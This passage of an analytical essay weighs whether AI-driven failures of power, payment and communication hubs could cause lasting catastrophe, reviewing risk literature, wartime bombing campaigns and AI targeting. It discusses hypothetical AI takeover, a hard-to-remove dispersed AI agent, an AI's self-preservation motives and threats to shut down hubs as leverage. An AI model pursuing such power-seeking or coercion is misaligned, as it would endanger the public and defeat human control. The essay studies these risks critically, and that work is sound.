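Bales develops a longer version of the argument, with three premises. The first is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. The second is that these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would have done separately. The third is that the total damage will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that power stays divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents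 do not pursue their goals without limit. The catastrophe therefore does not start with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

To support the second premise, Bales describes four ways in which one harm can weaken a society's response to others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Dealing with one emergency can use up the people and money needed for another, as Covid did in Britain's health service. Rich people who can buy their way out of problems may lose interest in fixing them. Disinformation can stop people agreeing on what the problems are. The sudden loss of a hub fits the second mechanism best, because repairing it would occupy engineers and officials. The other three would mostly take years to develop.

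The premise about catastrophe is the weakest, and Bales calls the routes to it speculative. In one, a few people or states gain extreme power and keep it. In another, organisations hand so many decisions to AI systems that humans cannot take them back. In the third, AI systems seize power from a society too disorganised to resist. Broken hubs matter to the argument because they make it easier for people or AI systems to take control; none of the routes ends with infrastructure that stays broken.

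One difficulty with this is that a lasting dictatorship, or rule by machines, depends on working electricity, computing and communications. Bales briefly suggests that the state might first become weak enough for a coup and then regain strength under whoever carried it out. This could happen, but the damage would have to be severe enough to bring down the old institutions while leaving the new ones enough to govern with. Bales also sets aside ways AI could help, such as by strengthening cyber defence, to focus on the worst cases. The argument therefore gives a reason to investigate this possibility but doesn't show how likely it is.

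### The blackout of 2040

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about existential risk from AI. Under the decisive hypothesis, one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. An attack on hubs fits neither hypothesis neatly, because it is abrupt but the damage it does depends on the condition of the society it hits.

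Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and people can no longer tell authentic documents from fabricated ones. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets, riots follow, disinformation hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

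The trigger in this illustration is too large to fit Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that a modest shock could cause the collapse once enough damage has accumulated. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so readers cannot tell from the story whether the years of decline or the attack did most of the harm. A two-day blackout in one country would have been a better test, if she could explain why society in 2040 would never recover from it when society in 2020 would have recovered in a month.

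She does consider the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Those connections explain why trouble spreads but not why recovery would be impossible, and they also bring in food, spare parts and vaccines. Covid is an awkward example because the economies it shut down reopened.

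Kasirzadeh's governance proposals are more convincing than the scenario. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, alongside a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. EU supervisors already do something similar when they combine banks' registers of technology suppliers. But she leaves others to work out how much accumulated damage should trigger action, and without that threshold the monitors would not know when to raise the alarm.

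### From a local failure to a global one

Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious than any of these authors. They break the path from a local failure to an existential outcome into steps and ask what would have to be true at each one. A worse version of the payments outage from the previous section can serve as an example.

In this argument, catastrophe begins with a malfunction, a misuse or an organisation's mistake, which need not look serious at the time. A small disruption to a critical service can matter more than a large failure in an isolated system. The number of connections a component has is a poor guide to its importance, which depends on the functions that rely on it. In one example, a bank's AI agent stops the system that other banks use to settle their debts.

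Propagation comes next. Wholesalers stop delivering to shops that can't pay, and pharmacies and petrol stations run low. Sienicki and Sienicki write the sequence as

E₀ → E₁ → E₂ → … → Eₙ

where E₀ is the initiating event and each arrow means only that one disruption may make the next more likely or more severe. The sequence can branch, stop or go into reverse. If the wholesalers agree to deliver on credit, it may stop at the first arrow. The authors cite mathematical models of cascades in dependent networks, but say that nobody can apply them to real infrastructure without evidence of what actually depends on what, and of the protections in place.

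Feedback makes a cascade harder to contain when a failure hinders its own repair. For example, the engineers who could restore the payment system may be unable to buy fuel to reach it. Feedback can also limit a cascade, for instance if the shortage prompts a government to release emergency fuel. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that the direction and strength of the feedback have to be established for each system, and cannot be assumed from the fact that its parts are connected.

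The next stage is loss of coordination, written as a fall in K_coord(t). This quantity combines working communications, clear authority, reliable information and usable procedures at time t, and nobody has a scale for measuring it. In the example, towns may still organise themselves well while national coordination fails.

The last step is a failure to recover. For this step, the paper only describes what someone else would have to demonstrate. It offers no case or mechanism of its own and does not claim to.

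Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for every step because the evidence is so uneven. Engineers have studied for decades how failures spread, but there is hardly any evidence about whether a society would ever recover. A reader who finds the engineering work convincing may become just as confident that recovery would never happen. Suppose, for illustration, that an initiating event has happened and each of the four later steps has a 50 per cent chance of following the one before. The chance of reaching the last step is about 6 per cent. Proving beyond doubt that the failure would propagate raises it only to 12.5 per cent, because the other three steps are as uncertain as before. Sienicki and Sienicki give no such figures, and they point out that some catastrophes would skip steps or go through several at once.

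They would prefer researchers to measure narrower things: how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often intervention then works, and how often a service recovers from a specified disruption. Exercises and small incidents could supply some of this data. But recovery from a local incident would be little evidence about recovery from a civilisation-scale disaster, in which the neighbouring regions that would normally help are also in trouble.

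Extinction needs a separate analysis because it requires everyone to die. People live in very different places and rely on infrastructure to very different degrees. A cascade that leaves a city hungry may barely affect a village that grows its own food and draws its own water. Anyone who argues that a cascade would cause extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the villagers too, because a stopped payment system or control room would not.

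### What would make the loss permanent

These works contain four possible reasons why a society might never regain what it had before its hubs failed.

Repairs may depend on the services that have stopped, which could leave a country without power for a long time. But people can rebuild in pieces, beginning wherever local coordination survives, so this dependence explains a collapse lasting years better than it explains a permanent one.

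Dubber and Lazar think that removing a widely dispersed AI agent could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. That would be extraordinarily expensive, but it would make recovery possible. The loss would be permanent only if the agent could keep breaking networks faster than people could rebuild them.

A second threat may arrive while society is weak. Bales mentions pandemics and nuclear war, and Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt make the same point using HIV. This is the most plausible route to extinction, because the second threat could kill people directly. How much the loss of hubs contributes depends on how long they are down. If a severe pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of starting in any given year, the chance that one starts during a month-long outage is below 0.1 per cent. Over a ten-year collapse, it is nearly 10 per cent. A short outage therefore adds to this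 risk mainly when it helps cause the second threat. The most obvious example is war, which could start if a government mistakes a blackout for the beginning of an attack.

Somebody may instead take control during the disorder and never give it up, as in Bales's account. An outage of a few weeks might be enough, provided that the new rulers could stay in control after it ended.

All four arguments depend on something besides the hubs stopping: a failure to rebuild locally, a persistent adversary, another disaster or a seizure of power. The published case is therefore that hub failure could lead to permanent loss by making other dangers worse. That may still be a strong reason to protect the hubs.

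Sienicki and Sienicki note that a safety measure can lower the chance of recovering from a catastrophe while making the world safer overall. The chance of recovery can therefore be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 10 per cent, made up of 9 percentage points from recoverable kinds and 1 from permanent kinds. If stronger hubs cut these to 1 point and half a point, the chance of recovery, given a catastrophe, falls from 90 per cent to about 67 per cent, even though the chance of permanent loss has halved.

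### The capture of Atahualpa

Francisco Pizarro's small force took over the much larger Inca empire by seizing its emperor, Atahualpa. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses this case to argue that an AI would not need overwhelming technology to do something similar. Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers. He obtained a meeting with Atahualpa by promising that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue and took him hostage. The imperial forces nearby backed away. For months Pizarro gave orders to the empire through his prisoner, whom he eventually murdered.

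Kokotajlo concludes from historical cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world despite few resources, only a modest lead in technology and cunning, little local knowledge, and infighting. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

Kokotajlo's account of the conquest includes three circumstances that this lesson omits: a devastating plague had struck the empire, Atahualpa had only just defeated his brother in a civil war that was still going on, and the Spaniards had local allies, including some of the Inca generals, who helped them take the capital, Cuzco. When critics pressed him about disease, Kokotajlo added a caveat that limited the lesson to times of chaos. He later withdrew it, saying that he had read three long histories and now thought his original claims correct. His best evidence for leaving the caveat out is Afonso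 de Albuquerque's conquests. By 1513 Afonso had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, though he too depended on local allies. Those ports are also closer to hubs than an emperor is, because trade between many states passed through them.

The Incas could still field large armies after the capture of the man at the centre of their command network, which complicates the analogy further. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and raised a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. When he besieged Cuzco in 1536, thousands of Andean allies fought for the Spanish. Spain did not complete its conquest until 1572, forty years after the ambush.

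Pizarro also kept the network running, and the captive emperor was valuable to him because people still obeyed the emperor's orders. The case therefore gives some support to concerns about an AI that gains control of hubs, but very little to the claim that a society falls apart when its hubs stop working.

### Objections and replies

When systems fail, societies improvise. Shops record who owes what, hospitals go back to paper, and over time institutions learn from what went wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, nuclear power, medicine and finance have all become better at managing their hazards, but reply that institutions can adapt and still fall behind if the danger grows faster than the safeguards. Unlike an accident, a human attacker or a hostile AI may also notice a workaround and respond to it. The objection that societies adapt therefore applies to all three kinds of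 cause, but most strongly to accidents.

A different objection applies only to an AI that acts for itself. Such an AI needs electricity, and data centres and networks that people maintain and repair, so by bringing down the grid it would destroy what it runs on. The objection doesn't apply to a human attacker who uses AI as a tool and can do without it afterwards, or to an accident, which involves no plan.

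The usual argument for fearing a superintelligence strengthens this objection. As Kasirzadeh explains it, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. An AI that reasoned this way would have a reason to keep power stations working. In her account of the decisive hypothesis, the AI takes control of factories and energy grids and uses them.

One reply, from Sienicki and Sienicki, is that an AI need not stay active during a cascade, because a single action might start failures that continue without it. This shows that an AI could cause a cascade, but not why it would. A better reply is that some AI systems may not have self-preservation as a goal. An AI pursuing a narrow task that ends within the hour doesn't need electricity next week, and may do great damage through recklessness. An AI might also shut down hubs in one region while running in another, and Dubber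 and Lazar's dispersed agent would be well placed to survive that. Alternatively, it might only threaten to shut them down.

These replies weaken the objection but do not refute it. It still counts heavily against the scenario in which an AI with long-term aims deliberately causes a lasting worldwide collapse. Chips wear out and cooling systems break, so until machines could mine, manufacture and repair everything they depend on, causing such a collapse would shorten the time the AI could keep running. The objection is much weaker against scenarios involving regional outages, reckless agents or an AI that prefers to control the hubs and keep them working.

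Disruption might also do some good by alerting people. Bales acknowledges that dramatic accidents with AI could lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. An outage is hard to miss, unlike the slow erosion that Kasirzadeh describes, and Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt want people to catch problems while they are still small. The risk of alerting people is a serious deterrent for an AI acting for itself, because its opponents will learn what they are facing if an attack fails to disable them. It also deters some human attackers, such as a government that hopes to stay hidden, but not one that wants its enemy to know who turned off the power, which is the purpose of the coercive weapons that worry Dubber and Lazar.

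A warning is useful only to people who can still act on it. If the telephones are down, officials may know that something is badly wrong but be unable to find out what it is or agree on a response. An outage that leaves communications working is probably the best warning a society could get, but the lessons from one that cuts them off may help only the people who have to deal with the next attack.

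The remaining objection is that deaths are irreversible and most outages are not, whoever or whatever is responsible. Sienicki and Sienicki's distinctions provide a partial answer. A disaster that leaves more survivors than another can still do more lasting harm if it destroys the knowledge and organisation they need to rebuild. On that view, a death toll alone cannot measure how much of its future a society has lost. But this answer works only for outages that lead to a lasting collapse or something worse. The objection is correct for an outage that ends within days and kills few people, such as a brief payment system failure. A government that could prevent either that outage or an engineered pandemic that would kill a million people should prevent the pandemic.

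## Military doctrine on attacking systems, and what happened when it was tried

Armed forces have hoped for about a century that an enemy would collapse after losing a few vital facilities, and several have gone to war relying on it. They used mostly bombs and missiles. But the idea assumes that the country under attack depends heavily on a small number of facilities, and that assumption is equally true or false if an AI system causes the losses.

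The doctrines predict that a society or army will stop functioning when its critical systems are attacked, and that its leaders will then give in. A blackout can do terrible harm without producing a surrender, and in an accident nobody is demanding one. A doctrine that failed to win wars might therefore still be right about how fragile societies are.

### The industrial web

In the 1930s, instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School, which trained the US Army's air officers, developed what became known as the industrial web theory. They never wrote it down in a single document. In *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*, West (1999) pieced it together from lecture notes, course texts and the instructors' papers.

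Muir Fairchild, who taught bombardment at the school, told students in 1939 that a modern economy depends on each of its elements continuing to work. He cited the United States in the First World War, where speeding up production had caused food and fuel shortages, congested railways and labour unrest, even though no enemy had bombed American factories. He reasoned that if an undamaged economy struggled that much, destroying a few of its vital parts ought to stop the rest.

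The instructors expected civilians to press their government to end the war. Another of them, Donald Wilson, argued in 1933 that people whose daily lives had been disrupted would lose faith in their armed forces and demand peace until the government asked for it. Some of the faculty opposed bombing civilians directly, partly because they found it repugnant and partly because they thought its effects would be temporary. In August 1941, former instructors wrote the theory into AWPD-1, the plan for an air war against Germany, and concentrated on electric power, transport and oil.

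Fairchild's evidence was weaker than it looked. The American economy of 1917 and 1918 had shortages because it was producing so much, and it kept producing. Americans complained about prices and fuel, but they did not make their government sue for peace.

### The enemy as a system

Colonel John Warden, who led a US Air Force planning team in the Pentagon, revived the idea for the 1991 war against Iraq and published it in 1995 as "The Enemy as a System". He pictured a state as five rings, with its leaders at the centre, surrounded by essential supplies, infrastructure, population and armed forces. He put leaders at the centre because only they can make concessions. Warden thought modern states were fragile because they have a small number of vital facilities, which are expensive and hard to repair and have few backups. If a country lost many of them almost at once, its leaders would be unable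 to respond, which he called strategic paralysis.

Warden differed from the interwar instructors on morale. He thought nobody could predict how bombing would affect it, and he gave a formula to explain why that need not matter:

physical strength × morale = outcome

If physical strength falls to nearly zero, so does the product, however determined the enemy is. But if bombing halves a country's physical strength and anger at the bombing doubles its people's determination, the product stays the same. Warden could therefore ignore morale only if the destruction was close to complete.

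West concludes that the two theories are more alike than different. The instructors and Warden both thought an analyst could find the points that everything else depended on, but the instructors expected the population to force a change of policy, while Warden expected the leaders to run out of options.

### Effects-based operations

David Deptula, an officer who had worked with Warden, was the main planner of the 1991 air attacks. He became the leading advocate of effects-based operations, in which planners start from the change they want in an enemy's behaviour and work back to actions. Its premise was that an enemy can become ineffective without being destroyed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013), the operators of some Iraqi power plants shut them down to avoid having them bombed, which had the same effect as bombing them.

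US Joint Forces Command, which developed concepts for all the American services, expanded effects-based operations by adding system-of-systems analysis. This treats an enemy as several independently run systems, such as its politics, economy and armed forces, that together produce something none produces alone. The command's staff hoped to work out how a change in one system would affect the others. This was far more ambitious than Deptula's approach, because it meant predicting how a whole society would respond.

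General James Mattis took over the command in November 2007 and ended the experiment on 14 August 2008. His staff would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the terms and concepts of effects-based operations or system-of-systems analysis. Mattis, in *USJFCOM Commander’s Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, gave several reasons:

- Enemies think and adapt. They have free will, so they may respond to an attack in ways that nobody foresaw.
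- The methods promised false precision. War has too many changing variables for anyone to calculate the outcome of an action, and Mattis thought the promise had given headquarters an unhealthy appetite for information.
- Planners would need to know more about an enemy than anyone can find out.

Mattis also objected that the approach was complicated, moved decisions up to headquarters and used language that officers could not follow. His main example was Israel's 2006 war against the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah. Some Israeli officers believed that precise air attacks on critical military systems could immobilise Hezbollah with few or no ground troops. Mattis cited assessments that named this belief as one of the main causes of Israel's poor performance, though he accepted that there were others. A reader's comment on Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations* (2008),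 posted on the day of the order, put more of the blame on Israel's civilian leaders.

In the order, Mattis accepted that the methods had helped planners with "closed systems such as power grids, road networks, or railway infrastructure", where they could measure the results. He objected to treating a society as if it were a power grid. The exception matters for the claim about hubs, but even a grid is closed only until people repair it, ration its output or import electricity from neighbouring grids, and in a war they start doing all of this within hours.

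### The defenders' replies

Deptula replied that Mattis had blamed the original concept for faults that Joint Forces Command had introduced. He said the command itself had added the computer modelling, over Air Force objections, and had turned a way of thinking into a checklist with dozens of steps. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) likewise argues that the original concept never required perfect intelligence. Even Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who had campaigned against effects-based operations for years, agreed that the command's version had done the most damage. He also agreed that Warden and Deptula had been right to make planners think about systems and not just lists of targets.

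This reply rebuts part of the order. It is sensible to decide what an attack is for before making it, and Mattis wanted commanders to do that too. But the modest version of the doctrine also predicts less. If planners cannot foresee how an enemy will respond, they have no strong reason to expect a few losses to paralyze the enemy.

Some defenders thought the dispute was really about money and status. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the order as the end of a long effort by supporters of ground forces who felt threatened by the rise of airpower. The magazine belongs to an association that promotes the Air Force, so, like Mattis, it was not neutral in the dispute. *Improvisation Won't Do It*, the magazine's 2008 reply, also denied that anyone saw the approach as a "magic-bullet solution".

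The defenders' other argument was that the doctrine had worked, above all in 1991.

### Systems confrontation in Chinese doctrine

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), drew their own lessons from watching the United States fight after the Cold War. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes the resulting doctrine, based on Chinese military publications. PLA writers see modern war as a contest between "operational systems", temporary combinations of forces each side assembles for a particular conflict. Each system has five parts, which handle command, firepower, the contest over information, reconnaissance and support.

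An army of this kind depends on information passing quickly between its parts, so PLA writers expect it to lose "the will and ability to resist" if its connections fail, even with most of its soldiers and weapons intact. This resembles the claim about coordination hubs, but it concerns an army on a battlefield, not the society behind it.

In a later set of slides, *PLA Systems Attack*, Wuthnow adds the condition that the attacker's own system has to keep functioning. That condition is hard to meet, because an army that relies on its networks to paralyse an enemy is open to the same kind of attack.

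Engstrom notes that many of the systems in these publications were aspirations, and that the PLA had yet to field some of them. China has not fought a large war since 1979, so its doctrine, unlike the American theories, has no wartime record to examine.

### Germany, 1943 to 1945

The German case is unusually well documented. Investigators from the US Strategic Bombing Survey followed the Allied armies into Germany, collected factory records and questioned the officials who had run the war economy.

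Ball bearings looked like an ideal critical node. Almost every machine with moving parts needs them, and plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's supply. After an American raid in August 1943, output there fell to 35 per cent of its earlier level. A second raid in October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost about 60 bombers and did not return for four months.

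German managers used the time to disperse production. They drew on large stocks, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. The machine tools had also survived better than the buildings. By the autumn of 1944, output had returned to its old level despite further raids, and the survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production. The planners were right that the industry was concentrated, but they did not know how long Germany could manage with fewer bearings.

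Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, later claimed that sustained attacks on the ball-bearing industry would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months. Nobody can test this claim, but the results of the attacks on oil make it more plausible. Germany's synthetic fuel plants were producing 316,000 tons a month when the main attacks began in the spring of 1944. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Bombers kept returning as workers got the plants running again. The Leuna plant, which they attacked 22 times, averaged 9 per cent of its capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. Germany had too few substitutes for the lost fuel, and many of its tanks and aircraft could not operate.

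The attacks on railways and canals did the widest damage. German railway loadings fell from about 900,000 wagons a week in August 1944 to 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Factories ran out of coal and could not deliver what they made. The survey called this the decisive blow to the German economy, which did not really recover before the surrender.

Electricity was the exception, because the Allies never made a sustained attempt to destroy it. They believed the German grid could make up for local losses by moving power from elsewhere. The survey concluded after the war that they were wrong and that the system had been precarious throughout. By its figures, though, the number of critical nodes was not small, since the Allies would have had to destroy 95 power stations to remove just over half of Germany's generating capacity.

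The survey estimated that bombing killed about 300,000 German civilians. Most died in attacks on cities, and there is no separate count of deaths caused by the loss of fuel or transport. Civilian morale fell badly, but people kept working as long as they had the means, because the police state gave them little choice. Germany surrendered only after Allied armies had overrun it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites assessments that the bombing would not have succeeded without the ground campaign.

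The first prediction therefore came partly true in Germany. Losing fuel and transport crippled the economy, but only after months of repeated attacks on a country already fighting on several fronts. War on the Rocks, a defence website, makes a similar point about airpower in general in a critique of Warden's influence. It argues that long campaigns against supplies have helped win wars, but that the hope of a single decisive blow has distracted planners from such campaigns.

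### Iraq, 1991

The air campaign against Iraq, which began on 17 January 1991 with attacks on many kinds of target at once, came closer to what Warden wanted. Nearly 90 per cent of Iraq's generating capacity became unavailable, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study the US Air Force commissioned afterwards. About four months after the war, Iraq was generating roughly a fifth to a quarter of what it had before. Its capacity was still well below the pre-war level when the United States invaded in 2003, partly because sanctions restricted spare parts. American planners had wanted damage that Iraq could repair fairly quickly, so even the attack on a power grid did not have the effects they intended.

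Iraqi command became slower and clumsier under the bombing, but it was not paralysed. On 29 January, twelve days into the bombing, the Iraqi army sent troops from several divisions into Saudi Arabia and briefly captured the town of Khafji. Iraqi crews kept firing missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia until the last days of the war. These actions are hard to reconcile with Air & Space Forces Magazine's claim that Iraq's command network "no longer existed" by the first morning of the bombing. The Gulf War Air Power Survey concluded that the attacks had not completely cut Baghdad off from its forces and had fallen short of some airmen's hopes.

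The coalition achieved its main aim, Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait, after air attacks had worn down the Iraqi army and a ground offensive had defeated it in four days. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

The number of civilians who died is still in dispute. Most estimates are that the bombing directly killed between about 2,500 and 3,500. The lack of electricity also stopped water pumps and sewage treatment, and diarrhoeal disease spread. In 1992 a team led by the epidemiologist Alberto Ascherio published a survey of Iraqi households in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It estimated that about 46,900 more children under five had died between January and August 1991 than expected. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte estimated that worse health conditions after the war killed 111,000 people of all ages.

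It is much less clear how many of these people died because the power was off. Sanctions had been restricting Iraq's imports since August 1990. In March 1991 the government crushed uprisings in the south and north, and more than a million people fled their homes. Ascherio's own results suggest that the uprisings explain much of the increase in deaths. The risk of a child dying rose about fivefold in the north and more than threefold in the south, but only by about 60 per cent in Baghdad, which had also lost its electricity. Surveys after 2003 found no large and lasting rise in child mortality in the 1990s, although averaging over several years might obscure a surge of a few months.

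Even if the loss of electricity caused only a tenth of the 46,900 child deaths, that would be about 4,700, more than all the civilians killed directly. A long outage in a poor country under siege may therefore be both a disruption and a mass-casualty event, with the deaths occurring later.

### Serbia, 1999

NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999 to make President Slobodan Milošević withdraw his forces from Kosovo. On the night of 2 May, an attack on the electricity system cut power to about 70 per cent of the country. Jamie Shea, NATO's spokesman, said the alliance had "its finger on the light switch". Engineers restored most of the supply within about a day. Heavier attacks in late May left much of Belgrade short of water and caused damage that was still under repair after the war.

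Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed in the whole bombing campaign. There is no comparable count of deaths caused by the power cuts, which were mostly short and came in spring.

Milošević accepted NATO's terms in early June, so this is the best case for the second prediction. Stephen Hosmer, who studied the decision for RAND, concluded that Milošević gave in mainly because of the bombing, and in particular because he feared NATO would go on to destroy Serbia's remaining infrastructure. Other explanations are that Russia stopped supporting him, that NATO had begun to discuss a ground invasion, and that the final terms were milder than those he had rejected in March. All of these happened within a few weeks of one another, so their effects are hard to separate.

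On Hosmer's account, too, Serbia was not paralysed. Its army was largely intact when it left Kosovo, and its government could still negotiate and give orders. Milošević gave in because of the further losses he expected. NATO also failed in its first aim, to protect the people of Kosovo, since Serbian forces drove out some 850,000 of them during the bombing.

### Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Russian hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine for a few hours in 2015 and again in 2016. The missile and drone attacks that began on 10 October 2022 were much larger. After the strikes of 23 November, all the nuclear power stations under Ukrainian control disconnected from the grid and most of the country lost electricity. Operators began reconnecting the stations within about a day but rationed power for weeks.

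Russia resumed the campaign in the spring of 2024 and in less than three months destroyed or disabled about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand. The International Energy Agency estimated that by the middle of that year Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war capacity to destruction, damage and occupation. Crews can often reconnect customers in hours or days, but replacing a ruined power station takes years.

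The winter of 2025–26 was worse for many people than the first one. After a strike on 9 January 2026, Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, said that about 6,000 apartment blocks, roughly half the city's total, had no heating in freezing weather. Another attack, on 20 January, cut off heating to more than 5,000 blocks, most of which had only just got it back.

The 2022 strikes on Ukraine directly killed at least 77 civilians in roughly the first six weeks, according to UN human rights monitors. Nobody can calculate how many others died from cold or interrupted medical care, because millions of Ukrainians have left the country since the invasion and its population is not known precisely enough.

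Russia used its strikes on Ukraine's power grid to demand concessions. In November 2022 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Ukraine's leaders could end the suffering by meeting Russia's requirements. After four winters of attacks, they had still not accepted those terms. In polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, the share of Ukrainians who opposed giving up any territory fell from 85 per cent in December 2022, two months into the blackouts, to 51 per cent in December 2024. The blackouts may have contributed to that fall, but so did two more years of casualties and a failed counteroffensive.

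### How societies adapted

The societies in these wars often suffered enormous losses but mostly kept functioning. One reason is that when something becomes scarce, people give up its least valuable uses first. The economist Mancur Olson developed this argument in the 1960s from the history of wartime shortages.

Suppose a city uses ten units of electricity, and the most important use is worth 10, the next 9, and so on down to 1, for a total of 55. If the city loses three units and can choose which uses to give up, it loses 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, or about 11 per cent of the value. If the three units disappear at random, it loses 30 per cent on average. Ukraine's operators made something like this choice when they cut off districts in turn and kept hospitals supplied. To replace lost supply, shops and clinics bought generators, and Ukraine imported electricity from the European Union, whose grid it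 had joined in March 2022.

Adaptation has limits, as Germany's fuel shortage showed. It also works better against the loss of goods than against the loss of coordination, because choosing which uses to give up requires coordination. Someone has to know how much electricity is left, decide who gets it and send the instruction. In all four wars, most of the systems for doing this survived. Ukraine's grid controllers could still communicate with their power stations, and its banks kept transferring money.

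The wars are therefore good evidence that societies can lose a large share of their electricity or factories without collapsing. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if the communications and payments that people use to adapt stopped at the same time. The closest test is Iraq in 1991, where the coalition attacked the command network and damaged it, but the network kept working.

### Pape's criticism of coercive bombing

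The political scientist Robert Pape explained in *Bombing to Win* (1996) why attacks on a society rarely change its government's mind. He distinguished two ways bombing might work: punishment, which hurts civilians until the government gives in, and denial, which makes the government's military plans hopeless, so that it has nothing to gain by fighting on.

Pape argued that punishment with conventional weapons almost always fails. Modern states will bear heavy losses for something they care about, such as their territory, and people who lose electricity and water tend to blame the country that bombed them. Denial works more often. In his view, destroying the Iraqi army's ability to hold Kuwait, not attacking Baghdad, made the difference in 1991.

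Warden disagreed with Pape over whether airpower should concentrate on an enemy's centres of gravity or on its forces in the field. *Warden Vs Pape* (Bence, 2000) describes them as the two leading airpower theorists of the day. Warden could fairly say that he had never relied on punishment, since he too doubted that bombing could break civilian morale. Pape treated Warden's approach as a separate strategy, decapitation, and thought it failed because leaders are hard to kill or isolate and their successors may not want peace.

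Pape's account fits Germany and Ukraine well. Serbia is harder for it, unless the threat of a ground invasion did more than Hosmer thought.

Pape was explaining when bombing makes a government concede, but many of the actors who might use AI to disrupt hubs don't want concessions. A group that wants to cause as much harm as possible would consider a campaign like the one against Iraq's electricity a success, however little it influenced Saddam Hussein. Pape's findings are reassuring mainly about states, which have less reason to attack a hub if the attack is unlikely to get them what they want.

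### Whether more computing supplies the missing knowledge

Planners tried to solve the knowledge problem with computers long before modern AI. The Carnegie Endowment describes how, in the 1960s and 1970s, US forces scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and used computers to process the data, to help them attack North Vietnam's supply routes. The project was very expensive and at best mildly successful, and people on the ground easily fooled it.

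Today's tools are far better. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US war against Iran. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) puts the total number of targets struck in that war at more than 13,000. These figures show how fast a military staff can now work, but not whether it could predict Iran's response, the kind of prediction Mattis thought impossible.

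Mattis's objection covers two kinds of ignorance, and AI affects them differently. One is about facts that exist but are hard to find, such as the size of Germany's ball bearing stocks in 1943. A system that could read every available record might well have found them. The other is about how people will respond to an attack. No analysis in July 1943 could have uncovered the redesigns German engineers came up with after the first raid, because the engineers had not thought of them yet. An AI might have usefully estimated how likely a workaround was, but the estimate could have been wrong. Mattis had this second kind in mind when he wrote that no amount of technology would let anyone accurately "predict reactions of complex systems".

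Optimists have two answers. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI could measure how people react to an attack by tracking displays of emotion across many places over days and weeks, which no human staff could do. Planners would then know more about what an attack had done, but only after it had happened. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, put more weight on speed. It expected forces that combine people and AI to outclass those that do not by operating much faster. According to RAND, PLA planners also want AI and big data to support the next version of their systems warfare, and their success will depend largely on how well they apply those technologies.

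Sceptics doubt that more data always means more knowledge. The Atlantic Council warns that noisy data can add to the uncertainty of commanders who rely on AI, and that in complex systems it is hard to tell enemy interference from an ordinary malfunction. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* points out that a weapon can hit its coordinates perfectly even when the intelligence behind them is wrong. Johnson (2022) worries that the line between a machine's prediction and a commander's judgement will blur, so that officers accept forecasts they have no good reason to trust. Such forecasts would have the false precision Mattis complained of, but would be more persuasive.

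*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, data and machines by how well it fits and adapts to the situation it is used in. By that standard, AI should help most with the closed systems that Mattis exempted. Electricity flows through a damaged grid according to known physics, so a better model with more accurate data should improve predictions of that flow. AI should help less in predicting how a government or a frightened population will respond, because their responses follow no such laws and the people on the other side may be using AI to find their own workarounds.

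Mattis's objection therefore remains strong against attacks meant to control an enemy's behaviour, but it is much weaker against attacks meant only to cut the power, because that result was always easier to predict.

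## What models of dependent networks show

A power grid needs telephone lines, fuel and water from companies that themselves need electricity. Since about 2000, engineers have classified these dependencies and physicists have built simplified models of them. The physicists' best-known result is that two networks that depend on each other can collapse all at once after damage that either would have survived alone. The claim about hubs would be much stronger if real infrastructure behaved this way, but engineers who have compared the model with more realistic ones doubt that it does.

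### Four kinds of dependence

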